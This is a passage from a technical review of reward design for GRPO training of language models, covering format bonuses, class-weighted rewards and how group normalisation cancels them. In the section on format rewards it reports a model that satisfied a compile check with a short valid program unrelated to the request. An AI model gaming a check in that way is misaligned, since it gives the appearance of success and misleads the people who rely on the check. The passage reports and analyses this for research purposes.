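Fine-tuning alone raised the F1 score on captions from 47.3 to 63.6. Adding the format reward lowered the score to 61.6 but greatly improved compliance with the format. Yao and colleagues present the combined method as improving both format and quality because 61.6 is still well above 47.3, but the improvement in content came from the labels used in fine-tuning. The two-point loss may still be worthwhile for subtitles, which are useless if they don't fit on the screen.

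The format reward alone improved results for entity recognition and worsened them for captions. Entity recognition is the closer of the two to classification, and its F1 score rose by 4.3 points without any labels. Part of this gain may again come from more readable output, because a name with mismatched tags is hard to score as correct. To learn the caption format, the model had to change where it broke the lines, which also changed the content.

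A third task shows that output can meet the format requirements and still be wrong. The model had to write laboratory procedures in a chemical programming language, and format training raised the share of programs that compiled from 13.3% to 52.6%. In the example that Yao and colleagues examine, the model passed the check with a short, valid program unrelated to the request.

### When a format reward is harmful or unnecessary

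Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models directly by reinforcement learning and advise against strict format rewards. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On two models, they also tested a reward that gave −1 to any response that broke a format rule, such as a requirement to put the answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B produced longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

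The arithmetic of GRPO makes the Llama result plausible. Suppose a group has two correct answers outside the box, one wrong answer inside it, and five wrong answers outside it. If the extractor can read unboxed answers, the standard reward gives the two correct rollouts an advantage of +1.73 each. With the penalty, the wrong boxed answer scores 0 and the other seven rollouts score −1. The wrong boxed answer then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the correct ones get −0.38. A model that rarely boxes its answers will often produce groups like this, and training will discourage the reasoning that led it to correct answers.

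This does not explain the later decline of Qwen2.5-7B, which had little trouble with the format. Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to restricted exploration, but they show the comparison only as training curves for two models. The rule they tested was also unusually harsh, since a correct answer in the wrong format scored less than a wrong answer in the right one. A small format bonus might not do the same damage.

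With the correctness reward alone, average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and colleagues also found signs of new ability in Mistral-Small-24B, where the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model in pass@k, even with up to 128 attempts per problem. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, pass@64 hardly changed under any of the rewards. The two studies used different models and training data, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the format reward. Unreadable answers can also lower a base model's pass@k, which would exaggerate the improvement.

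Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also left out the format reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 if the text inside the answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. With a tenth of the training steps, the larger model outperformed DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run from the same base model on two mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The result shows that a model can perform well without a format bonus, but the algorithm and data also differed, so leaving out the bonus may not have caused the higher scores.

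In this experiment, the prompt still described the required tags, repeated the instruction to put the answer inside them, and ended with an opening think tag. Hu and colleagues were surprised that even the untrained models usually used the format, and the accuracy reward then reinforced this behavior.

### Reasoning tags and direct answers in classification

Whether a bonus that requires reasoning before the label is useful depends partly on whether the reasoning improves the choice of label. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (Jungo and Fischer, 2025) tested this on scanned documents such as letters, invoices and budgets. Jungo and Fischer used GRPO to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 images from ten classes. The model could earn up to 1.5 points for placing reasoning and answer tags in the right order, and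 1 point for the correct class.

The trained model was less accurate when its response began with an empty pair of reasoning tags, which made it go straight to the label. Accuracy on the ten classes it had seen in training fell from 90.2% with normal responses to 75.9% with direct answers. On six classes it had not seen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 58.3%.

These drops reflect both missing reasoning and unreadable answers, so they don't clearly show how much reasoning helps. Jungo and Fischer noticed that in roughly a third of its direct responses, the model stopped following the format and put everything inside the answer tags, where the extractor could no longer find the class reliably. Without a lenient extractor, the two effects can't be separated. The model had also practised only responses with reasoning, so the empty tags were unfamiliar to it.

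The result was different for a model that had first learned to name the class by supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 88.4% with reasoning and 91.1% without on the familiar classes, and 48.4% with reasoning and 50.0% without on the new ones. The model seems to have added reasoning to a decision it could make without it.

Jungo and Fischer also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning alone. On the ten familiar classes, accuracy was about equal, at 90.2% for reinforcement learning and 89.3% for fine-tuning. On the six new classes, reinforcement learning scored 78.7% and fine-tuning 43.2%, because the fine-tuned model often gave an old label even when the prompt did not list it. In another run, with all 16 classes in training, fine-tuning did better, by 85.6% to 77.5%. During that reinforcement learning run, the model sometimes answered before reasoning,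 so the reasoning could not help it choose the label. This still happened after the researchers made the reward for the order stricter. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tags, because the training method changed along with the response format.

Language-model judges provide a cleaner test. They read two responses to a request and choose the better one, which is a classification task with two labels. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to reason about such choices, then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for the right choice, with 0.5 subtracted for bad format. One variant repeated the GRPO stage from the same starting point without the format penalty. Another kept the original GRPO stage but used the earlier fine-tuning to teach the model to give its choice directly.

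The first four columns below show how often a judge chose correctly on four benchmarks, counting only cases where it was correct with the responses in both orders. The last column shows the percentage of correct choices that changed when the researchers added an irrelevant feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, so lower is better.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Changed by irrelevant features |
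|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, with format penalty | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning first, no format penalty | 77.9 | 42.9 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 13.6 |
| Direct choice first, then GRPO | 75.4 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 14.3 |

Removing the penalty lowered two of the four benchmark scores and raised the other two. The average fell by about one point because of a 6.8-point drop on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench score also ranged from 40.6 to 49.7 depending on which larger model had supplied the reasoning examples for fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, GRPO tends to skip the reasoning and reinforce the final choice directly. In content moderation, reasoning can shrink even when the reward includes a format term (see "How models game these rewards").

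The evidence that reasoning itself improves accuracy is somewhat firmer. All three judges trained to reason before choosing scored higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than the judge trained to choose directly, whichever model supplied their examples. On JudgeBench, however, the direct judge beat two of the three.

### Starting compliance, model strength and task

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how often the model follows the format before training. In GRPO, an all-or-nothing bonus has an effect only if a group contains both passing and failing rollouts. If each rollout passes with probability c, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

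1 − c⁸ − (1 − c)⁸.

The share of mixed groups is 99% when the model passes half the time, but only 8% when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. In the MATH-500 test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed about 87% of the time. At that rate, two groups in three would be mixed, which would allow quick learning followed by a plateau. The models in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* started with high compliance and hardly needed a bonus. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had low compliance, a harsh penalty discouraged correct answers.

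Any lasting gain from a format reward must come from ability the model already has, and Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a model that is weak at the task. But the gains they report do not follow model size or initial accuracy in any simple way. Mathstral-7B started with a MATH-500 score of 51.4%, slightly above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet format-only training changed its score by only 0.6 points. It may have had less trouble with the format or less hidden ability; the published scores do not show which.

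Whether format and content can improve together depends on the task. Line breaks in a subtitle are part of its content, but a box around a mathematical answer doesn't change the answer. Labels are more like boxed answers. They are already short and easy to extract, so the gain from making them easier to extract should run out quickly, and supervised fine-tuning on labelled examples can supply most of it beforehand. After that, a format bonus mainly keeps the model writing out its reasoning, which is worthwhile only if the reasoning improves the labels.

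However, formatting errors may be more common for some labels than others. Jungo and Fischer observed that their model seemed more likely to deviate from the format when the right class was hard to identify. If rare labels are also the hard ones, unreadable answers will reduce their recall the most, and a format bonus could raise their recall by more than it raises overall accuracy. None of these studies reports readability separately for rare and common labels, which would test this.

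## What a class-weighted accuracy reward asks for

If the correct label is y and its weight is w_y, the class-weighted accuracy reward is

r = w_y if the answer equals y, and 0 otherwise.

The weight depends on the recorded label, not on the model's answer. If the model classifies a harmful message as harmless, it doesn't receive the weight for "harmful". If it classifies a harmless message as harmful, it doesn't receive the weight for "harmless".

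Developers commonly make the weight inversely proportional to how often the label occurs. With N training examples, K classes and n_y examples of class y, the weight is

w_y = N / (K n_y).

In the running example, "harmful" gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10, and "harmless" gets 1,000 / (2 × 950), or about 0.526.

### Balanced accuracy as an average reward

These weights turn the average reward into balanced accuracy. Suppose the model correctly labels c_y of the n_y examples in class y. Adding up the rewards and dividing by N gives

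(1/N) × the sum over classes of c_y × N / (K n_y) = (1/K) × the sum over classes of c_y / n_y.

The fraction c_y / n_y is the recall of class y, so the right-hand side is the average of the recalls. The table shows the calculation for the constant answer and Models A and B, the invented models introduced earlier.

| | Reward from harmful messages | Reward from harmless messages | Average over 1,000 messages |
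|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | 0 | 500 | 0.500 |
| Model A | 300 | 484 | 0.784 |
| Model B | 450 | 450 | 0.900 |

The constant answer now earns 0.5 instead of 0.95, so perfect labelling improves on it by ten times as much (0.5 instead of 0.05). However, the identity applies to the average reward, and GRPO does not use raw rewards (see "When group normalisation cancels a class weight").

Class-weighted rewards are older than GRPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (2019) used a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on the rare class, and +λ and −λ on the common class. The method worked best when λ equalled the ratio of rare to common examples, which would be 50/950 here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) extended it to many classes, with weights proportional to 1/n_y. Subtracting the weight for a wrong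 answer, instead of giving zero reward, doubles the gap between right and wrong for every class, but the ratio between the classes stays at 19 to 1, so the best answer to any message is the same.

### The 5% threshold

Suppose that, from what the model can tell, a message has probability p of being harmful. Answering "harmful" earns w_pos × p on average, where w_pos is the weight for "harmful". Answering "harmless" earns w_neg × (1 − p). The first is larger when

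p > w_neg / (w_pos + w_neg).

The threshold is 50% with equal weights and 0.526 / 10.526, or 5%, with weights of 10 and 0.526. Harmful messages also make up 5% of the data, and the threshold always equals their share when there are two classes and inverse-frequency weights. The best policy is therefore to answer "harmful" whenever a message is more likely than average to be harmful.

If a message has a 20% chance of being harmful, the average reward is 10 × 0.2 = 2 for answering "harmful" and 0.526 × 0.8 = 0.42 for answering "harmless". "Harmful" therefore has the higher average reward, even though it will be wrong 80% of the time.

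Model B flags only 10% of harmless messages, but that means 95 false alarms against 45 correct flags, so about two in three of its flags are wrong. It still scores higher than Model A because the weights count one missed harmful message as much as 19 false alarms. Model B gains 150 points by catching 15 more harmful messages and loses 34 by raising 65 more false alarms. It would still score higher with up to 284 more false alarms than Model A.

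The reward also discourages the model from expressing doubt by varying its label across rollouts. If a message is harmful with probability p and the model answers "harmful" with probability a, the expected reward is a × w_pos × p + (1 − a) × w_neg × (1 − p). This is linear in a, so it is highest when a is 0 or 1, and the best policy always gives the same label to the same message. A message with a 6% chance of being harmful and one with a 90% chance should both get "harmful" in every rollout, so how often the model gives a label no longer indicates how likely the label is to be right.

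### Costs, base rates and adjusted scores

The threshold is a case of a general rule set out by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If correct answers cost nothing, a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, the best decision is to answer "positive" when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Putting w_neg for C_FP and w_pos for C_FN gives the threshold above.

Elkan also shows how to get the same decisions by changing the training data. Multiplying the number of negative examples by p* / (1 − p*) moves a classifier's threshold from 50% to p*. For a threshold of 5% the factor is 1/19, which cuts the 950 harmless messages to 50 and leaves a balanced dataset. Inverse-frequency weights therefore reward a model for behaving as if half of all messages were harmful.

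A developer can also leave the training alone and adjust the scores afterwards. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. They show that the best answer is the label with the largest value of

P(y | x) / P(y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of label y given the message x, and P(y) is the label's overall frequency. For the message with a 20% chance of being harmful, the ratios are 0.2/0.05 = 4 for "harmful" and 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 for "harmless", so the answer is again "harmful". Classifiers usually work with logits, which are scores on a logarithmic scale, and there the division becomes a subtraction of log P(y). In the running example, this moves the balance by log 19, or about 2.9, towards "harmful".

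The right value to subtract may differ from the label's frequency in the training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a model of limited capacity has its own effective prior, which one should estimate from the model's predictions. This seems especially relevant to a language model, which may favour one label before it has seen any of the 1,000 messages.

Elkan recommends learning probabilities from the data as they are and bringing in the costs only when making decisions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on supervised classifiers of chest X-rays and everyday images. It compared models trained with class weights to models trained without them whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. In most comparisons, one class had 99 times the weight of the others. The adjusted models had a lower average loss on the weighted objective itself in all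 seven comparisons. For pneumonia, the loss was 0.749 with later adjustment and 0.805 with weighted training. The final decisions differed less, but adjustment still did better in five comparisons and tied in two.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker incentive to learn. When one class has a very large weight, predicting it with high confidence is a good strategy for almost any image, so the model gains little more reward by telling images apart. In the extreme case, where only "harmful" has any weight, the model can earn the maximum reward by always answering "harmful", without learning anything about the images.

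This argument against training with weights has merit, but it applies less well to language models. The classifiers output a probability for each class, which is easy to adjust. When a language model reasons first, its reasoning may have already determined the answer by the time it writes the label, so the label's probability would be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Sampling many rollouts and counting the labels would give a better estimate but take many times more compute. Weighted training also did significantly better than unweighted training without adjustment, so a developer who can't adjust the predictions may still want the weights.

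Weights also matter less as a model gets better at the task. Menon and colleagues point out that a model with no errors on its training data is optimal under any set of weights. The same holds for the reward, because the weights only affect answers to messages the model is unsure about. If the model can always tell which messages are harmful, every p is 0 or 1, and thresholds of 5% and 50% give the same answers.

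### Costs for particular errors

A class weight depends only on the correct label. A full table of rewards has an entry for every pair of correct label and answer, so it can also give some wrong answers lower rewards than others.

With two labels, class weights can lead to the same best decisions as a separate reward for each outcome. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that decides whether to show advertisements during a conversation with an assistant. A correct decision earns 1, missing a suitable moment earns −1, and showing an advertisement at an unsuitable moment earns −2. If p is the probability that the moment is suitable, "yes" earns 3p − 2 on average and "no" earns 1 − 2p, so "yes" is better when p exceeds 60%. The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 2 for suitable moments and 3 for unsuitable ones. Class weights of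 2 and 3 would give the same threshold, because only these differences affect the choice.

With three or more labels, some wrong answers can be worse than others for the same correct label, and class weights can't reflect that difference. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model to give trading recommendations from "strong buy" to "strong sell". An exact match earns 1.00, and a mistake in the right direction earns 0.75. Recommending "strong buy" when the right answer was "strong sell" earns −2.25, and the opposite mistake earns −2.00. A class-weighted reward would give 0 for all these mistakes. Autor and colleagues give a medical version of the problem, in which a wrong diagnosis does less harm if it leads to much the same treatment as the right one.

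A full table is also easier to get wrong. Elkan discusses a cost table distributed with a well-known bank loan dataset. In it, refusing a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if they would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The 1 stands for lost profit, but the table measures its other costs from a different baseline, so its totals contradict the bank's accounts.

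### Rare labels and hard prompts

Some methods give extra weight to prompts that the model finds difficult. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, multiply every advantage in a group by

g = (1 − s)^γ,

where s is the share of correct rollouts in the group and γ, which is at least 0, sets the strength of the effect. They adapted the formula from focal loss, a method in supervised learning that reduces the influence of easy examples. With γ = 1, a group with two correct rollouts in eight keeps 75% of its advantages, and a group with seven in eight keeps 12.5%.

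This formula does not use the recorded label. A confusing harmless message gets a large focal weight and an obvious threat gets a small one, whereas class weighting would give the harmless message 0.526 and the threat 10. The two kinds of weight favour similar examples early in training if the model mostly fails on the rare class, but they diverge as it learns to recognise the obvious cases.

They also serve different purposes. Plyusov and colleagues want to preserve unusual correct solutions to a problem, which training can suppress in favour of common ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, their weight raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. That gain has no clear counterpart in a task with two possible answers. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also weights prompts by their success rate, and reports benefits particularly for reinforcement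 learning from scratch.

### F1 as a reward

Under a class-weighted reward, the value of a correct answer is known in advance and does not depend on the other messages. F1 can't be calculated by adding up fixed points per message, because one more false alarm lowers F1 more for a model that flags few messages than for one that flags many.

The best threshold for F1 therefore depends on the classifier's performance. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can achieve. The same arithmetic applies to flagging one more message. Model A has an F1 of 54.5% on harmful messages, so another flag raises its expected score only if the message has more than a 27.3% chance of being harmful. Model B has an F1 of 47.4%, so its threshold is 23.7%. For balanced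 accuracy, the threshold is 5% for both models.

This can lead a classifier to predict a rare class far too often or far too rarely. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information about individual messages maximises F1 by flagging everything. In the running example, this gives an F1 of 9.5% on harmful messages, compared with 0% for flagging nothing, while balanced accuracy is 50% either way. They warn that a system tuned for macro-F1 over 26,853 medical subject headings could assign rare headings frequently just because it had no information about them. When a classifier does have some information, maximising F1 can make it too cautious. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds that in simple statistical models, the evidence needed to predict a class grows without limit as the class becomes rarer, so the classifier with the best F1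 may find almost none of that class's members.

F1 makes more sense as a reward when one output carries many labels, because a single rollout then has its own true positives, false positives and false negatives. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, used it to train a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A separate classifier reads each generated report and marks 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, as present or absent. The reward compares these marks with those for the reference report:

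R = 2TP_w / (2TP_w + FP_w + FN_w).

Each count is a weighted sum over the 14 observations. An observation's weight is proportional to q^(−0.5), where q is its share of all positive labels in the training data, and the weights are scaled to average 1. An observation 100 times rarer than another therefore gets 10 times its weight, whereas an exponent of −1 would give it 100 times the weight.

Suppose a reference report contains a common finding with a weight of 0.4 and a finding 25 times rarer with a weight of 2. A generated report that mentions only the common finding scores 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. One that mentions only the rare finding scores 4/4.4, or 0.91. Without weights, both would score 0.67.

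This reward treats false alarms differently from a class-weighted reward for single labels. If the model reports both findings but also makes up a common one, its reward falls from 1 to 0.92. If it makes up a rare one instead, the reward falls to 0.71, because a rare observation has a large weight both when the model misses it and when the model makes it up. In the moderation example, a model that wrongly answers "harmful" loses only the small weight for "harmless". The F1 reward therefore gives the model less incentive to guess rare labels.

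A cruder option for outputs with many labels is to weight each example as a whole. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), on extracting patients' perspectives from text as structured codes, gives each training example a single weight based on its rarest code, so the common codes in that example carry the same high weight. The method trains on preferences between outputs and does not use a reward, but a reward could be weighted the same way.

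### When inverse-frequency weights are justified

The argument for weights of N / (K n_y) depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: all classes matter equally, each label is as common in training as in use, and the labels of rare examples are reliable.

Whether two classes matter equally is a value judgement that label counts can't settle. One missed harmful message counts as much as 19 false alarms only because there are 19 times as many harmless messages. If harmful messages became half as common, the ratio would rise to 39, although each missed threat would do no more damage. Zuo and colleagues wanted a heavier penalty for false alarms instead, because an unwelcome advertisement can damage users' trust while a missed opportunity is less visible. If only a tenth of conversations suited an advertisement, inverse-frequency weights would put the threshold at 10%, far below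 the 60% implied by their rewards.

The weights also don't suit a developer who will be judged on plain accuracy. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that with unequal class costs, the classifier with the lowest weighted loss need not be the most accurate, even with unlimited data. For example, if a message has a 49% chance of being harmful, "harmless" is more likely to be correct, but the weights give "harmful" the higher expected reward.

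Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment, since it treats a missed threat as exactly as bad as a false alarm. Equal weights are a defensible default when the relative harm of the two errors is unknown, and they are the right choice if balanced accuracy is the measure of success. If the relative harm is known even roughly, it is better to base the ratio of the weights on it.

A mismatch between training and use can lower precision without changing balanced accuracy. Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier for balanced accuracy stays the same when label frequencies change, provided the mix of messages within each class stays the same. Model B would keep its balanced accuracy of 90% on a platform where only 0.5% of messages were harmful. But out of 1,000 messages it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch four or five harmful ones, so its precision would fall from 32%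 to about 4%.

A developer can also cause problems by correcting for imbalance twice. Suppose the developer collects extra harmful messages until they make up half the training set. The formula now gives both labels a weight of 1. If the developer keeps the old weights of 10 and 0.526, the threshold for flagging is a 5% probability of harm on the training set, which corresponds to about 0.28% on live messages, where harmful content is much rarer. The model would learn to flag almost anything with even a slight hint of harm.

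The messages within a class may also differ between training and use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes they don't, which is doubtful for rare classes because a few examples cover so little of their variety. Fifty harmful training messages might include many insults and only one attempted fraud. A weight of 10 makes all fifty count for more but doesn't add examples of other kinds of harm.

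Label errors are the most direct problem. Suppose annotators record ten of the 950 harmless messages as harmful. Sixty messages are then recorded as harmful, each with a weight of 8.33, and one in six of those labels is wrong. A model with perfect judgement would lose 1 percentage point of plain accuracy on these ten errors, but 8.3 points of weighted reward. If annotators instead record ten harmful messages as harmless, the same model loses only about half a point of weighted reward. Errors that put common examples into the rare class do far more damage than the reverse, and they are easy to make because there are so many common examples to mislabel. Focal weights could increase the damage, since a good model will usually disagree with a wrong label, which makes the message look difficult.

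A smaller exponent limits the damage. With the exponent of −0.5 that Huang and colleagues use for observations, the weight ratio in the running example would be the square root of 19, or about 4.4, and the threshold would be 18.7%. Their labels are also imperfect. A radiologist gave the reference reports a mean grade of 3.88, not far above the 3.47 for the model's own reports.

Checking the rare labels before training addresses the problem more directly, and takes little work when there are only fifty of them. Zuo and colleagues automate part of this check. A language model writes an explanation for each human label, and a second step removes the example from supervised fine-tuning if the explanation does not support the label. One explanation was an argument that the human label was incorrect. This kind of filter can remove a correct but difficult label as easily as a wrong one, and in a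 class of fifty, each removal takes out 2% of the examples.

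## When group normalisation cancels a class weight

In its simplest form, class weighting has no effect on GRPO. A group contains rollouts for a single message, and a message has one correct label, so the same weight multiplies every reward in the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes the weight.

### Why the weight disappears

Let c_i be 1 if rollout i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight of the correct label. The reward is r_i = w × c_i. Multiplying every reward by a positive w also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by w, so

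A_i = (w c_i − w × mean(c)) / (w × std(c)) = (c_i − mean(c)) / std(c).

In the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, a weight of 10 makes the rewards two 10s and six zeros, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 7.5 / 4.33, or +1.73, the same as without the weight.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *ViRA* that GRPO's advantages stay the same if one multiplies all the rewards in a group by a positive number and adds a constant, even if both differ from group to group. In a numerical check reported in *SetGRPO* (2026), rescaling the rewards of stored responses in four ways, with the model held fixed, caused no systematic change in the training coefficients.

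The same problem arises with weights that aren't based on class. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) wanted to give larger rewards for success on hard prompts, so they derived a multiplier for each prompt from the starting model's success rate. They show that GRPO's normalisation cancels this multiplier when it is applied to a right-or-wrong reward. Their method for graded rewards, such as the share of test cases a program passes, survives normalisation because it changes the relative spacing between reward levels. This requires at least three levels, and a right-or-wrong reward has only two.

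In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation. If the constant is 0.0001, a correct rollout in the example gets an advantage of 1.7320 with a weight of 10 and 1.7313 with the 0.526 used for harmless messages. The constant matters only when the differences in reward are tiny. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that the advantages before and after such a rescaling of the rewards remain proportional.

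Lin and colleagues also show that the squared advantages in a group average exactly 1 unless all its rewards are equal. A harmful message therefore has no more total influence than a harmless one, and there are still 19 times as many harmless messages.

### The threshold returns to 50%

The class weights were meant to lower the threshold for answering "harmful" from a 50% chance of harm to 5%. GRPO's updates undo this.

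Suppose some messages look the same to the model, and a share p of them are harmful. In a group of G rollouts, k answer "harmful". If the message is harmful, those k rollouts are correct, and each gets +√((G−k)/k). If it is harmless, they are wrong, and each gets −√((G−k)/k). The average advantage of answering "harmful" is therefore

(2p − 1) × √((G−k)/k),

which is positive only when p is above 50%. The weights have dropped out, and training favours whichever label is more likely to be correct. For a message with a 20% chance of being harmful, the weighted reward favours "harmful", but GRPO pushes the model towards "harmless". The developer has specified balanced accuracy and gets updates that favour plain accuracy.

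For questions with two possible answers, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise derives a gradient that depends on which answer gets the higher reward, but not on how much higher it is.

GRPO still weights prompts by how often the model succeeds on them. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this implicit weight as 1/√(s(1−s)), where s is the success rate. A prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for one that it solves half the time. This weighting does not favour the rare class as such. For example, a model that answers "harmful" 5% of the time on every message is right 5% of the time on harmful messages and 95% of the time on harmless ones, so both kinds have a weight of about 4.6.

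The symmetry depends on each answer being either right or wrong. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses models that answer with a probability and finds that dividing by the standard deviation then introduces a separate factor for each outcome, which biases the advantages.

### A larger penalty with the same advantage

The same holds for any reward with two levels, such as the format bonuses of −1 or +1 described earlier. If a share s of the group earns a high reward h and the rest earn a low reward l, the standard deviation is (h − l) × √(s(1−s)). The gap h − l is a factor in both the numerator and denominator of each advantage, so it cancels and the advantages depend only on s.

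Group normalisation can also magnify a very small difference in reward. Lin and colleagues consider a group of twelve correct rollouts, one of which receives a small penalty for zooming into the photograph unnecessarily. That rollout's advantage is −√11, or −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets an advantage of only −1.

Canale (2026) encountered this cancellation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* while training a model to sort security alerts. The alerts came from a simulated company network, so the correct answers were known. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, read each alert and the events behind it, then answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" verdict could close the alert without an analyst seeing it.

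The model first went through one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. Canale then applied GRPO to 320 prompts with eight rollouts each. The reward for the verdict was as follows:

| Verdict | The alert is an attack | The alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

The model also had to cite events as evidence. The reward fell by the share of cited events that did not appear in the evidence, and rose by half the share that belonged to the attack.

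Suppose an alert has probability p of being an attack. If we ignore the citations, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5p. Closing is better than review when p is below 0.4. A "malicious" verdict earns 1.5p − 0.5, which is better than review only when p is above 0.5.

Canale tested the models on 83 alerts from attack types absent from training. The supervised model wrongly closed 36% of them, and the six GRPO runs from that model closed between 43% and 86%. One possible explanation is that GRPO trained the model to close any alert to which it assigned less than a 40% chance of being an attack, and that the model gave unfamiliar attacks a low probability. Canale could not test this directly because every fine-tuned model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

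In two of the six runs, Canale tried to remedy this with a fivefold penalty for closing an attack. Measured by average reward, this penalty lowers the break-even probability from 40% to 15%. The two runs repeated earlier ones using the same data and random seeds, with only the penalty changed.

| | Unfamiliar attacks closed | Familiar attacks closed | False alarms closed | Groups with a training signal |
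|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 36.1% | 10.6% | 89.3% | not applicable |
| First seed, penalty 1 | 56.6% | 14.1% | 95.0% | 31 of 320 |
| First seed, penalty 5 | 43.4% | 13.5% | 96.2% | 39 of 320 |
| Second seed, penalty 1 | 67.5% | 17.1% | 94.3% | 23 of 320 |
| Second seed, penalty 5 | 69.9% | 17.6% | 96.2% | 23 of 320 |

With the larger penalty, the model closed 11 fewer of the 83 unfamiliar attacks on one seed and two more on the other. Even the improvement may be due to chance, because three runs with the original penalty that differed only in prompt order and sampling closed between 57% and 86%.

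The arithmetic of GRPO explains part of this. Suppose one rollout closes an attack and the other seven send it to review. The rewards are −1 and seven times 0.5 with the original penalty, or −5 and seven times 0.5 with the larger one. The closure's advantage is −2.47 either way. (The formula used so far gives −2.65. Canale's figure uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by seven instead of eight and makes every advantage about 6% smaller.)

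The break-even probability of 40% also comes from the average reward. In groups that contain only closures and reviews, review earns more reward on an attack and closing earns more on a false alarm. Normalisation makes these two margins count equally, as in the previous subsection, so the break-even probability becomes 50% whatever the penalty.

The penalty does matter when all three verdicts appear. Suppose six rollouts on an attack answer "malicious", one asks for review and one closes the alert. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 moves the closure's advantage only from −2.56 to −2.64, but moves the review's from −0.28 to +0.16. The larger penalty barely discourages closing any further, and mainly starts reinforcing review. Differences in the citation terms can also create extra reward levels, so the penalty may not cancel exactly in every group with two verdicts.

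The experiment has little power to measure any of this, because so few groups gave a training signal. In each of the six runs, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups had unequal rewards. In the rest, the supervised model already earned the same reward for all eight rollouts. Canale concludes that a proper test of the explanation would have to change which verdict earns the most, since changing the penalty for a closure alters the training signal so little. A second epoch of supervised training worked better than any of the GRPO runs, after which the model closed 13% of the unfamiliar attacks.

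### What happens when a format bonus adds a third level

A class weight no longer cancels completely if the reward also includes an unweighted format bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 for a correctly formatted response. In a group of eight, two rollouts are correct, five are well formatted but wrong, and one is malformed and earns nothing. The rewards are

- w + 0.5 for each correct rollout,
- 0.5 for each wrong one,
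- 0 for the malformed one.

With w = 1, the mean is (2 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.6875, and the standard deviation is 0.496. With w = 10, the mean is 2.9375 and the standard deviation is 4.369. The table gives the resulting advantages and those for the weight of a harmless message.

| Class weight | Correct | Wrong | Malformed | Gap between wrong and malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.526 | +1.48 | −0.22 | −1.84 | 1.62 |
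| 1 | +1.64 | −0.38 | −1.39 | 1.01 |
| 10 | +1.73 | −0.56 | −0.67 | 0.11 |

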